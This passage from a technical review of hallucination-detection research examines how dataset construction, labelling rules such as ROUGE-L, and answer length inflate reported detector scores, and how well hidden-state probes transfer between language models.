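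Another measure, similarity to the nearest cluster, separated wrong-well from coverage-gap prompts in 8 of 20 runs with the larger set, but from center-drift prompts in only 3. Korun suggests that a larger model might distinguish wrong-well from center-drift prompts more clearly, but this remains untested.

The same caution applies to detectors that score tokens. Frasca and colleagues kept the texts in their training and test sets separate, which prevents the most obvious leak. But the margins they report for CHARM, such as the ±0.006 around 0.748 on NQ, measure only the variation between three training runs on the same data. Estimating how much the result would change with different questions would require resampling whole answers, keeping each answer's tokens together.

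## How much of the measured accuracy comes from the test data?

Researchers test detectors on texts already labelled as hallucinated or correct. If the two groups also differ in wording, length or author, a detector can separate them without recognising falsehood. In one comparison on HaluEval, for example, a detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the language model wrote its own answers instead of reading the ones supplied with the benchmark.

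### Where hallucinated examples come from

Belikova and Rykov sort datasets by how their errors arose. In natural datasets, a model attempts a task and annotators then look for errors. In synthetic datasets, the makers create the errors on purpose. In semi-natural datasets, a model makes the errors itself, but under conditions chosen to produce them.

One synthetic method is to instruct a model to write false answers, as HaluEval did with ChatGPT. The instruction can affect tone, length and vocabulary, because a model told to write a convincing false answer may add details that it would leave out of a true one. The correct answers often come from another source, such as human reference answers, so the correct and false answers can also have different authors.

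Other researchers build test sets by altering correct text. HADES contains passages with altered wording, and FAVA-Bench contains inserted factual errors. An altered passage keeps most of the original's style, but a new word may fit its surroundings badly, and a detector may then flag it for being unlikely rather than false. The method of alteration also limits which errors occur. For instance, a program that only replaces names never produces a faulty inference.

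When test data is made by swapping answers between questions, the wrong answers differ from the correct ones in topic rather than style. A swapped answer can be an accurate sentence in ordinary prose, but it is about the wrong thing, so any measure of similarity to the question or source can detect it.

In the semi-natural dataset PsiloQA, a model answered each question without the passage it needed. HaluEval-Wild instead uses real user queries that are likely to cause failures. If the correct examples in such a dataset came from easier questions or fuller prompts, a detector could learn to recognise those differences instead of hallucination. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) created an extreme difference between the two classes by using one model to write all the hallucinated answers and another to write all the correct ones.

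Annotating natural errors avoids most of these traces. However, a model's errors tend to concentrate on certain subjects, so a detector may learn which subjects the model gets wrong. Human annotation is also expensive, and many researchers replace it with an automatic rule that can leave its own trace.

### A baseline that compares words

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with six datasets and compared them with a baseline that uses only the words of the answers. For HaluEval, MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases, the prompt contains supplied answers. The paper describes the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated.

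The table gives AUROC for the baseline and three of the detectors. SAPLMA is a probe on the hidden state of an answer's last token. DRIFT, the researchers' own method, trains a logistic regression on the differences between average hidden states from four of the model's upper layers.

| Dataset | Items | Words only | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 500 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
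| Legal cases | 499 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | 500 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,634 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | 500 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The baseline represents each text by its TF-IDF weights. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by the logarithm of its rarity in the collection. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 answers, "is" and "the" occur in every answer, "capital" in 10, "Sydney" in 5 and "Canberra" in 2. The common words then have a weight of ln(1000/1000) = 0, and the others have weights of 4.6, 5.3 and 6.2. "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" share only the weight for "capital", so their cosine similarity is

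4.6² / (√(4.6² + 6.2²) × √(4.6² + 5.3²)) ≈ 0.39

Hussain and Kantarcioglu define the baseline's score as this similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. The definition must be incomplete, because it gives one number for the pair and so can't rank the two answers. If the program instead compared each answer with the reference, a correct answer identical to the reference would always score 1. The AUROC would then be near 1 on every dataset where correct answers and references are identical, which doesn't fit the 0.71 on MedHallu.

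Whatever the exact procedure, the definition relies on a reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have. The 0.98 on HaluEval is good evidence that the dataset's true and false answers differ in wording, but weaker evidence that a false answer can be identified from its wording alone. Marín's 0.941 for similarity between question and answer is more direct evidence that this is possible, because measuring that similarity doesn't require a reference answer.

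### Which detectors keep an advantage?

The researchers flag a detector's result as a possible artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's. On HaluEval, no detector could beat the baseline by that much, because the baseline is already too close to the maximum AUROC of 1. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA passes with a margin of 0.06, but DRIFT is flagged because its margin is only 0.04. Both pass on HaluBench, with margins of about 0.14.

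They also ran SAPLMA and DRIFT on 11 other models. The baseline doesn't involve the language model, so its values are the same for all 12. On HaluBench, both detectors score above the baseline with 11 of the 12 models. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA does so with two and DRIFT with one, and DRIFT's average of 0.67 is below the baseline.

A few other detectors also exceed the baseline. On MedHallu, a classifier trained on token probabilities reached 0.87. Two of the researchers' own methods scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on several datasets, but the researchers attribute those scores on the supplied answers to how the pairs were built. On legal cases, only one of these two methods beat the baseline, and most detectors scored close to chance.

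The 0.05 rule is a useful warning, but two detectors with the same AUROC may rely on different evidence. A stronger test would combine the baseline's score with the detector's and measure how much the combination improves on the baseline alone.

The HaluEval rerun is better evidence. DRIFT's AUROC dropped by 0.34 when Llama wrote its own answers, so the 0.96 is a poor measure of how well DRIFT detects Llama's own errors. We can't tell from the rerun how much of the drop comes from wording, because spontaneous errors may also be harder to detect than deliberate ones.

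Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main table includes RAGTruth scores of 0.39 and 0.78, but they say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and conclude from this that the benchmark is unsolved. The 0.78 came from a probe that uses how much the hidden states vary between ten sampled answers, and they don't explain why it did so well.

Calling RAGTruth freely generated is also a problem in this experiment, because its human labels apply to answers by older models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. Llama 3.3 must have read those answers rather than written its own, or the labels would not match. HaluBench raises the same question, because one set of labels can't fit new answers from 12 different models. The poor results on RAGTruth may partly mean that a reader model's hidden states contain little information about another model's errors.

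Other figures in the paper conflict too. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table, 0.89 in the table of statistical checks and 0.40 in the table of transfer results. The baseline on HaluBench is 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another. Independent evidence supports the general warning about HaluEval, but the individual values need replication.

None of the 22 detectors uses a semantic graph or the embedding of a finished answer. The warning still applies to methods that do, because an encoder receives every word that the baseline uses. On HaluEval, the baseline's 0.98 is higher than the 0.805 for Marín's ratio of angles and the average of 0.921 for CausalGaze's attention graphs. Neither result can count as evidence of a structural difference until the method's developers show that it adds something to a comparison of words. Graph methods tested on annotated summaries or GPT-3's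 biographies avoid this particular artefact, because no one instructed a model to write the errors in those texts.

### Labels based on shared words

Even when a model makes its own errors, the labels can favour some detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) studied ROUGE-L, a score that many researchers use to label answers automatically. It is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision (*P*) is the length of this sequence divided by that of the answer, and recall (*R*) is its length divided by that of the reference. The score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and answers that score below 0.3 usually count as hallucinated.

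Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". A model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of the reply's twelve words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15. The rule labels this correct answer hallucinated. For a one-word reference, a correct answer of *n* words scores 2/(*n* + 1), so the rule rejects every correct answer longer than five words. The rule also accepts the wrong answer "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", because the shared word gives it a score of 0.5.

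Janiak and colleagues compared these labels with judgments by GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD). Without example answers in the prompt, Mistral got 7.8% of NQ-Open questions right according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o-mini. At least 31% of its answers were therefore correct according to GPT-4o-mini but hallucinated according to ROUGE-L.

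The table gives average AUROC over the three question sets, again without examples in the prompt:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank (spread of hidden states) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
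| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length is the best detector for both models because the labels depend heavily on length. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best. Among published detectors, perplexity drops the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

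In another test, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no new claims. AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L still rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

The judge's labels also contain errors. Three annotators checked 200 Mistral answers, and the agreement score with their labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers say they chose answers on which the two methods conflicted, so these scores don't apply to answers in general. The reported recalls don't quite fit that description. If the methods disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would flag each real hallucination and their recalls would sum to 100%, but both recalls are 95.7%.

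### Answer length as a detector

Length was still informative with the judge's labels, but less so. In the next test, the prompt contained five example questions with short answers. Two of the length measures use ten sampled answers per question. The values are average AUROC over the same question sets.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
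| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that length can rival complex detectors. Length matches several of them, but semantic entropy is better than every length measure for both models. The best length measure also differs between the models, so someone choosing one in advance would not know which to use.

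Refusals are probably a further artefact in the Llama results. The study counts them as hallucinations, and with examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. These refusals make up about 27% of the answers labelled hallucinated. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", so length would help a detector recognise refusals, even though they make no false claim. Mistral refused only 117 questions, so refusals can't explain its results.

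Some detectors' scores largely follow response length. EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so the two share between 68% and 80% of their variation (the squared correlation). For semantic entropy, the correlations are 0.44 and 0.63, or 19% to 40% of the variation.

Answer length can also affect graphs of sampled answers. As answers gain details, fewer pairs imply each other, and the graph appears more scattered even if the main answer never changes. The standard deviation of the lengths is itself a crude measure of scatter between samples. In graphs of extracted claims, a longer answer usually produces more nodes. This gives a rule like GraphEval's, which flags the whole answer if one triple fails, more chances to flag it.

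### Is length a real trait of hallucination?

A difference in length may be real rather than an artefact, and Janiak and colleagues suggest two reasons why false answers might be longer. A model may add context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and an early error may lead to others that build on it. If wrong answers are longer when a model answers freely and the labels are sound, a detector can legitimately use length. The same applies to wording, including the more story-like style that Sui and colleagues found.

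A simpler explanation, which requires no change in how the model writes, is that longer answers contain more claims that could be false. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has about a 40% chance. Length then predicts whether an answer contains an error but not which claim is false. If this were the only cause, labeling each claim separately would remove the link between length and error. Under the researchers' two explanations, some of that link would remain.

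The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to flag risky answers, as long as the relationship holds in use. But it does matter for the claim that hallucinated content has a distinctive structure. A graph or embedding detector's results support that claim only if it separates true from false answers of similar length and style. Marín's human-written pairs come close to this comparison because he matched their lengths, but different people wrote the true and false answers.

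This defence is weaker for HaluEval. Its hallucinated answers also tend to be longer than its correct ones, but the instruction to write false answers could have caused this, so it doesn't confirm that naturally occurring hallucinations are longer.

### Detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* avoids several of these problems. Each language model writes its own answers, and all 16 detectors use the same answers, labels and data splits. GPT-4o-mini assigns the labels by comparing answers with references, and the benchmark excludes refusals. The main test covers 17 datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families.

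Greater access to the model helps less than one might expect. Depending on the model, detectors that use only text have an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. Those that use output probabilities average 0.65 to 0.68, and those that use internal states average 0.65 to 0.69. The differences within each group are much larger, as the results for answers by Qwen3 8B show:

| Detector | Access | Average | Lowest | Highest |
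|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment variant | text | 0.62 | 0.51 (MBPP, programming) | 0.84 (TriviaQA) |
| Semantic entropy | probabilities | 0.59 | 0.52 (Belebele, multilingual) | 0.72 (HumanEval, programming) |
| Self-evaluation | probabilities | 0.72 | 0.54 (Belebele) | 0.97 (HotpotQA) |
| EigenScore | internal states | 0.61 | 0.53 (MBPP) | 0.74 (TriviaQA) |
| MIND | internal states | 0.74 | 0.58 (HotpotQA) | 0.90 (TriviaQA) |
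| SAPLMA | internal states | 0.76 | 0.57 (MBPP) | 0.95 (HotpotQA) |

SAPLMA and MIND do best, but in this benchmark both train on labelled answers from the dataset they are tested on. Self-evaluation, which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, comes third without any training.

On RAGTruth, SAPLMA's AUROC is between 0.70 and 0.78 in *OpenHalDet*, depending on the model, but only 0.46 for Llama 3.3 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX*. One likely reason is that the models in *OpenHalDet* wrote the answers that the probe checks. *OpenHalDet* also uses labels from GPT-4o-mini instead of human annotators. Evidently, at least some internal-state detectors can work on RAGTruth.

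There are two reasons to be cautious about the published scores. First, every HotpotQA score for Qwen3 8B is a multiple of 1/128. A test with only 64 pairs of hallucinated and correct answers would produce such scores if ties count as half, so the 0.97 and 0.95 may be based on only a few hallucinations. Second, none of the published scores is below 0.5, although a detector with no information should score below 0.5 about half the time. The benchmark may replace any score below 0.5 with one minus that score. With a standard error of 0.05, a useless detector would then average 0.54, and the weakest results would look better than they are.

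The benchmark doesn't include a detector based on a semantic graph. The closest is lexical similarity, which compares the wording of five sampled answers and averages 0.61 for Qwen3 8B and 0.69 for Llama 3.2 3B. Semantic entropy, which compares meanings, averages 0.59 and 0.62, so comparing meanings had no advantage with so few samples. Graph methods refine the comparison of meanings, so they would need to score higher than both detectors on the same answers.

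It also does not test an outside language model as a detector. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so testing the same model as a judge would be partly circular. *PARALLAX* and *The Illusion of Progress* lack such a test too, and none of these studies shows how embedding or graph detectors compare with the strongest judges of 2026.

### Scores that measure different things

A detector's score on one dataset doesn't apply to other datasets, even when the data is natural and has careful human labels. Belikova and Rykov treat each score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together, because the score depends on the answers, the evidence, the unit of text, the labels and the measure. They therefore don't average published results into one accuracy for each kind of detector.

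They show the effect of the measure on 154 English examples in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They scored each person's marks like a detector's output, against the words that most of the other annotators had marked. The average F1 was 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly and 0.65 when every shared character counted. When the reference included everything that at least one other annotator had marked, the scores were 0.07 and 0.57.

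A detector that locates hallucinated words could therefore appear to fail even if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. More lenient measures can make a poor detector look good. Belikova and Rykov propose one that gives full credit to any prediction inside a marked passage, and they point out that a detector could get a perfect score by marking a single character in each passage.

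### How often a flag is right

Coverage and the false positive rate don't depend directly on how common hallucinations are, but the share of flags that are right does. If *c* is coverage, *f* the false positive rate and π the share of answers that are hallucinated, that share is

*c*π / (*c*π + *f*(1 − π))

Take a detector with 80% coverage and a 30% false positive rate. In the bell-curve model, these values correspond to an AUROC of 0.83, better than any detector's average for Qwen3 8B in *OpenHalDet*. The table applies it to 1,000 answers:

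| | 5% hallucinated | 40% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 320 of 400 |
| Correct answers flagged | 285 of 950 | 180 of 600 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 325 (12%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Unflagged answers that are hallucinated | 10 of 675 (1.5%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

When 5% of answers are hallucinated, about seven of every eight flags are false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 4% while catching the same share of hallucinations. It could still be useful as a first filter, since unflagged answers are hallucinated less than a third as often as answers overall.

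Test data rarely have such a low error rate. Half the items in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluEval and HaluBench samples are hallucinated, and at that rate 73% of the same detector's flags are correct. In Janiak and colleagues' tests without example answers, Llama answered wrongly or refused to answer 29% of TriviaQA questions and 75% of SQuAD questions. At those rates, 52% of the detector's flags would be correct on TriviaQA and 89% on SQuAD, even though it is equally able to separate correct answers from the rest.

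A low false positive rate matters most when errors are rare. With the 67% coverage and 7% false positive rate that Sinha measured for GPT-4o-mini on HaluEval, 34% of its flags would be right at a 5% error rate. That is nearly three times the share for the detector in the table, which has higher coverage. The estimate is rough, because the share ranges from 20% to 54% across Sinha's confidence interval for the false positive rate.

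These calculations assume that coverage and the false positive rate stay the same when the error rate changes, but they may not. A model that makes fewer errors may also make different ones, such as the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found semantic entropy could not detect. Anyone deploying a detector would need to measure coverage and the false positive rate on answers from their own model and task.

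## Do the differences hold across language models?

A detector's classifier uses hidden states from one language model (the reader) to check text generated by the same model or another one (the writer). Changing the writer gives the detector text from a new source, while changing the reader gives the classifier hidden states from a model not used in its training. If a detector uses the writer's own hidden states, moving it to another model changes both. Reported losses range from about 0.02 AUROC to a drop to chance level, and the distinction between the two changes explains much of that range.

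### Links to the source in text by six models

A detector built on text embeddings keeps the same encoder, so only the writer changes. Jianru Shen compared six writers in this way in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 5,767 RAGTruth answers to 989 questions. With the links set at a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, Shen measured five features of each answer's graph:

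- sentence coverage: the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage
- support density: the share of passages that an answer sentence links to, averaged over the sentences
- agreement: the average similarity between linked passages
- connectivity: the share of answer sentences that a path of links connects to the question
- isolation: the share of answer sentences with no links, which is one minus sentence coverage

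A combined score adds sentence coverage, support density and connectivity, subtracts isolation, then divides the result by three. Suppose an answer has four sentences and the system retrieved two passages, both linked to the question. One sentence links to both passages, two link to one passage each, and one has no links. The score is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

Grounded answers should score higher than hallucinated ones, but a logistic regression on all five features had an AUROC of only 0.556 on the 875 test answers, below the 0.589 for sentence coverage alone. Shen argues that grounded answers score higher for some models and lower for others, so the signal cancels out when the answers are pooled. In the table, the gap is the average score of grounded answers minus that of hallucinated ones. The counts are estimates from each model's overall hallucination rate.

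| Writer | Hallucinated test answers | Gap, threshold 0.4 | Gap, threshold 0.6 | AUROC, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76 of 149 | +0.016 | +0.037 | 0.493 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60 of 149 | +0.029 | +0.092 | 0.536 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48 of 148 | +0.007 | +0.041 | 0.528 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 of 142 | −0.010 | +0.094 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 of 141 | −0.008 | +0.102 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 146 | −0.038 | +0.019 | 0.456 |

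At the threshold of 0.4, the gap is positive for the three Llama 2 models and negative for the others. Shen attributes this to Llama 2 departing from the passages when it hallucinates, while the GPT models keep close to their wording. In one example, Llama 2 13B mentions a SIM card that appears in none of the passages, and the answer gets the lowest possible score. In another, GPT-4 adds an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning a laptop keyboard, but its phrasing matches the passages and the answer gets the highest possible score.

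### Is the reversal real?

The evidence for a reversal is weak. With *n*₁ hallucinated and *n*₂ correct answers, an uninformative detector's AUROC has a standard error of about √((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1)/(12*n*₁*n*₂)), which is 0.12 for GPT-4, 0.09 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for the other models. Only GPT-3.5's AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than one standard error. At 0.244, it is nearly three standard errors below 0.5, but it is based on about 11 hallucinated answers.

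The individual features don't show a shared reversal either. The AUROC of sentence coverage is 0.293 for GPT-3.5 and 0.601 for GPT-4, on opposite sides of chance. GPT-4's most informative feature is agreement, at 0.772. Agreement depends only on the passages, so at most this result shows that GPT-4's few errors came on questions whose passages resembled one another. It doesn't support Shen's interpretation that GPT-4's hallucinations mirror the passages.

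The direction of the gap also depends on the threshold. Between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, the gap rises steadily for every model. Four of the six gaps are negative at 0.3, three at 0.4, one at 0.5 and none at 0.6 or 0.7. Shen defends 0.4 as the only threshold at which all six models show the expected split, but this criterion assumes the split it is meant to support. Shen also describes the two groups of answers as converging at high thresholds, although the average size of the gap grows from 0.018 at 0.4 to 0.064 at 0.6. At 0.6 and 0.7, grounded answers score higher for all six models, as the method originally predicted. The paper doesn't give the AUROC at those thresholds, so the method may still be a weak detector.

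To show that pooling hides a signal, Shen reversed the sign of the scores for GPT and Mistral answers, which raised the overall AUROC to 0.669. But the AUROC among the Llama answers was only 0.524, and the reversal lowered the AUROC among the GPT and Mistral answers from 0.509 to 0.491. The improvement must therefore come from comparisons between Llama answers and GPT or Mistral answers. By the estimated counts, these make up 53% of all pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, and their AUROC would have to be about 0.81 to produce the overall result.

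Such comparisons are easy because the models hallucinate at different rates. Llama 2 models generated about 71% of the hallucinated test answers but only 43% of the correct ones. A score based only on whether a Llama 2 model generated the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Ranking the answers by the overall hallucination rate of the model that generated them would give about 0.73, without using the text. The 0.669 is therefore not evidence that the graphs contain a strong signal in opposite directions.

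Sinha's conformal detector showed no clear difference between model families on RAGTruth. The ten-model sampling study by Ricco, Onofri and colleagues didn't test whether a direction fitted on one model works on another, because it fitted a new direction for each model and question.

### One reader for all six writers

RAGTruth's text does contain a signal of hallucination that has the same direction for all six models that wrote the answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave the source, question and answer to an open model that had not written the answer. They averaged this model's hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, then trained a logistic regression on the averages for 15,090 labelled answers. With four different open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC on 2,700 test answers was between 0.879 and 0.894.

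The table shows results for the largest reader, Qwen 2.5 14B. LettuceDetect is a text classifier trained to mark unsupported passages. The test answers include summaries and descriptions of structured data as well as answers to questions, so the figures are not directly comparable with Shen's.

| Writer | Hallucinated | LettuceDetect | Probe on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
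| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 |

The pooled value is again higher than the average for single writers because hallucination rates differ between writers. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the single-writer average to 0.896, so some of the two detectors' mistakes differ.

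All six models that wrote the answers also appear in the training data. To test the probe on an unseen model, the researchers removed each one from training in turn, keeping the amount of training data constant. The average AUROC rose slightly, by 0.002 to 0.004. However, every source in RAGTruth has an answer from each of the six models, so the probe could have been trained on the same source with another model's answer. When the researchers also kept the test sources out of training, AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, ranging from −0.018 to +0.013 across models. They conclude that testing on an unseen model lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

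The probe's ranking of answers transfers across language models better than its threshold does. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, its F1 score is 0.76 on all answers but only 0.40 on answers from each of the two GPT models, which hallucinate much less often. A developer who applies the probe to a new language model would need to choose a new threshold.

These results also help to interpret the near-chance scores that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX* reported for most probes on RAGTruth. A reader's hidden states do contain information about another model's errors, so the low scores must have another cause. The choice of token may be one, since SAPLMA uses only the last token. In a smaller test by Rathmayr and colleagues, probes on the second-last token scored 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for probes on the average over the answer. Overfitting may be another cause. With default settings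 and all 5,120 numbers per answer, the probe on Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.80 on test data. Reducing the input to 512 numbers raised the test result to 0.894, and stronger regularization worked about as well. *PARALLAX* used only 500 RAGTruth answers, so overfitting could be worse there.

Asking each reader directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, far below those of the probes. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled RAGTruth answers, while the readers received a single untuned prompt and no examples.

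### False names, dates and citations

Detectors also transfer between language models when they judge whether text is true rather than whether a source supports it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and each detail gets the highest score among its tokens.

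The researchers trained a separate probe for each of five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, using that model's own text. These probes include LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The researchers then used each model's probe to check text by the other four models. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe on Mistral Small 24B also did about as well after training on Llama 3.1 8B's text as after training on Mistral's own, with differences within 0.02.

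Larger readers were better at checking every writer's text, and larger writers' text was harder for every reader to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger writer may state true facts that a smaller reader hasn't learned. That would make the probe partly a test of the reader's knowledge, like the second model in Tan and colleagues' method. Larger readers also had larger adapters, so model size may not explain all of their advantage.

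Part of the transfer could have a simpler cause, since the five models answered the same kinds of prompts and one annotator labelled all the text. If models invent case citations more often than city names, a probe could score citations higher in every model's text without detecting which ones are false. Scoring each detail by its type alone would show how much this contributes. Detail type can't explain all of the transfer, because linear probes trained on facts also reached 0.85 to 0.86 on mathematical answers, which contain no such details.

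The labels limit how precise these results can be. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. In the main test, the two Llama models' LoRA probes caught only 68% to 72% of invented details at a false positive rate of 10%, even on text from their own model.

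### How much does the writer's own state add?

Language models have a small measured advantage in detecting errors in their own text, which suggests that the errors leave traces other models can also detect. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) built probes by adding a few trainable vectors to a model's input, then tested them on TriviaQA answers by Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. Each probe generally did best on answers written by the model it was built on. But for any given model's answers, the best probe was usually the one built on Qwen 3 32B, the largest model, whether or not that model had written the answers.

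Changing the dataset reduced detection performance far more than changing the model that wrote the text. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of three datasets and tested them on the third, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, even though Gemma 3 12B both wrote and read the text in every test.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested how well a model reading a text can find the first token of a hallucinated passage. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an AUC-PR of 0.242 reading text by the larger Mistral 7B, compared with 0.221 for Mistral reading its own text. Qwen did better only with classifiers that label the whole token sequence jointly. With simpler classifiers, Mistral did slightly better.

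These comparisons suggest that most of what probes detect is available from the finished text and the reader's knowledge. A probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that a model is in a special internal state when it makes an error. The comparisons don't show whether the same is true of attention graphs, because none of these fixed-reader experiments used one.

### Readers that saw only one writer

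A detector can work without access to the internals of the model that wrote the text and still depend on that model's style. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, call their probe "generator-agnostic" because a separate model reads the text. Their experiments vary the model that reads the text, but each dataset has a single writer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated sentences for two collections of news summaries, CNN/DM and XSum. o4-mini wrote the story endings in ContraTales, a set of logical contradictions such as a bald character going for a haircut.

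With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the probe's F1 score was 0.99 on CNN/DM, 0.97 on XSum and 0.75 on ContraTales. The ContraTales result is modest, because flagging every ending would score 0.67 if half of them are contradictory. With Gemma 2 27B, the ContraTales score was 0.84. A probe trained on one news collection lost little accuracy on the other, while the score for a measure of shared words fell from 0.78 to 0.42. However, the same model wrote the false sentences in both collections under the same instructions, so the probe may have been detecting traces of those instructions. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could inflate their results.

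Their other experiments suggest that the probe's direction may separate new content from repeated content. When they ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, repetitive passages scored lowest. They also shifted Gemma 2 2B's hidden states along this direction as it began to summarize articles. Shifting towards "hallucinated" gave a hallucination rate of 86% and almost no repetition, while shifting the other way gave a hallucination rate of 35% but a repetition rate of 84%. Whether content is repeated is related to whether the source supports it, but the two are not identical, because a faithful paraphrase contains new wording and a false claim can reuse the source's words.

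Rathmayr and colleagues gave their probes a harder transfer test, training them on RAGTruth and testing them on HaluEval without further training. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Answer length may partly explain the high values for question answering. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's questions, and HaluEval's false answers also tend to be longer than its correct ones, so a probe that learned to use length on RAGTruth would benefit from it on HaluEval. Length explains little of the result on RAGTruth as a whole, where comparing only answers of similar length lowered the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. The researchers did not publish the same check for HaluEval.

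### Moving a probe to another reader

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one model's hidden states did not transfer to other models. It trained three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, with each model reading its own answers. The probes worked well on the model they were trained on, but on either of the other two their AUROC fell close to 0.5, which is chance level, even though all three models have hidden states of the same length.

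A probe trained on one language model's hidden states can fail on another's. Developers train the models independently, so there is no reason for the 17th number in one model's hidden state to mean the same as the 17th in another's. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and false answers differ from true ones by (1, 0) in one model and by (0, 1) in another. A probe trained on the first model learns the weights (1, 0), so it gives true and false answers from the second model the same score, although the second model's hidden states separate them perfectly.

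This failure is consistent with the small losses in the fixed-reader experiments. When Llama reads Qwen's answer, the probe still receives Llama's hidden states, so its weights still apply. Retraining the probe for each reader also solves the problem. The four readers in *Grounding Probes* differed by only 0.015 in AUROC because each had its own probe. Different readers evidently encode similar information in different coordinates.

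### Relations within a model's hidden states

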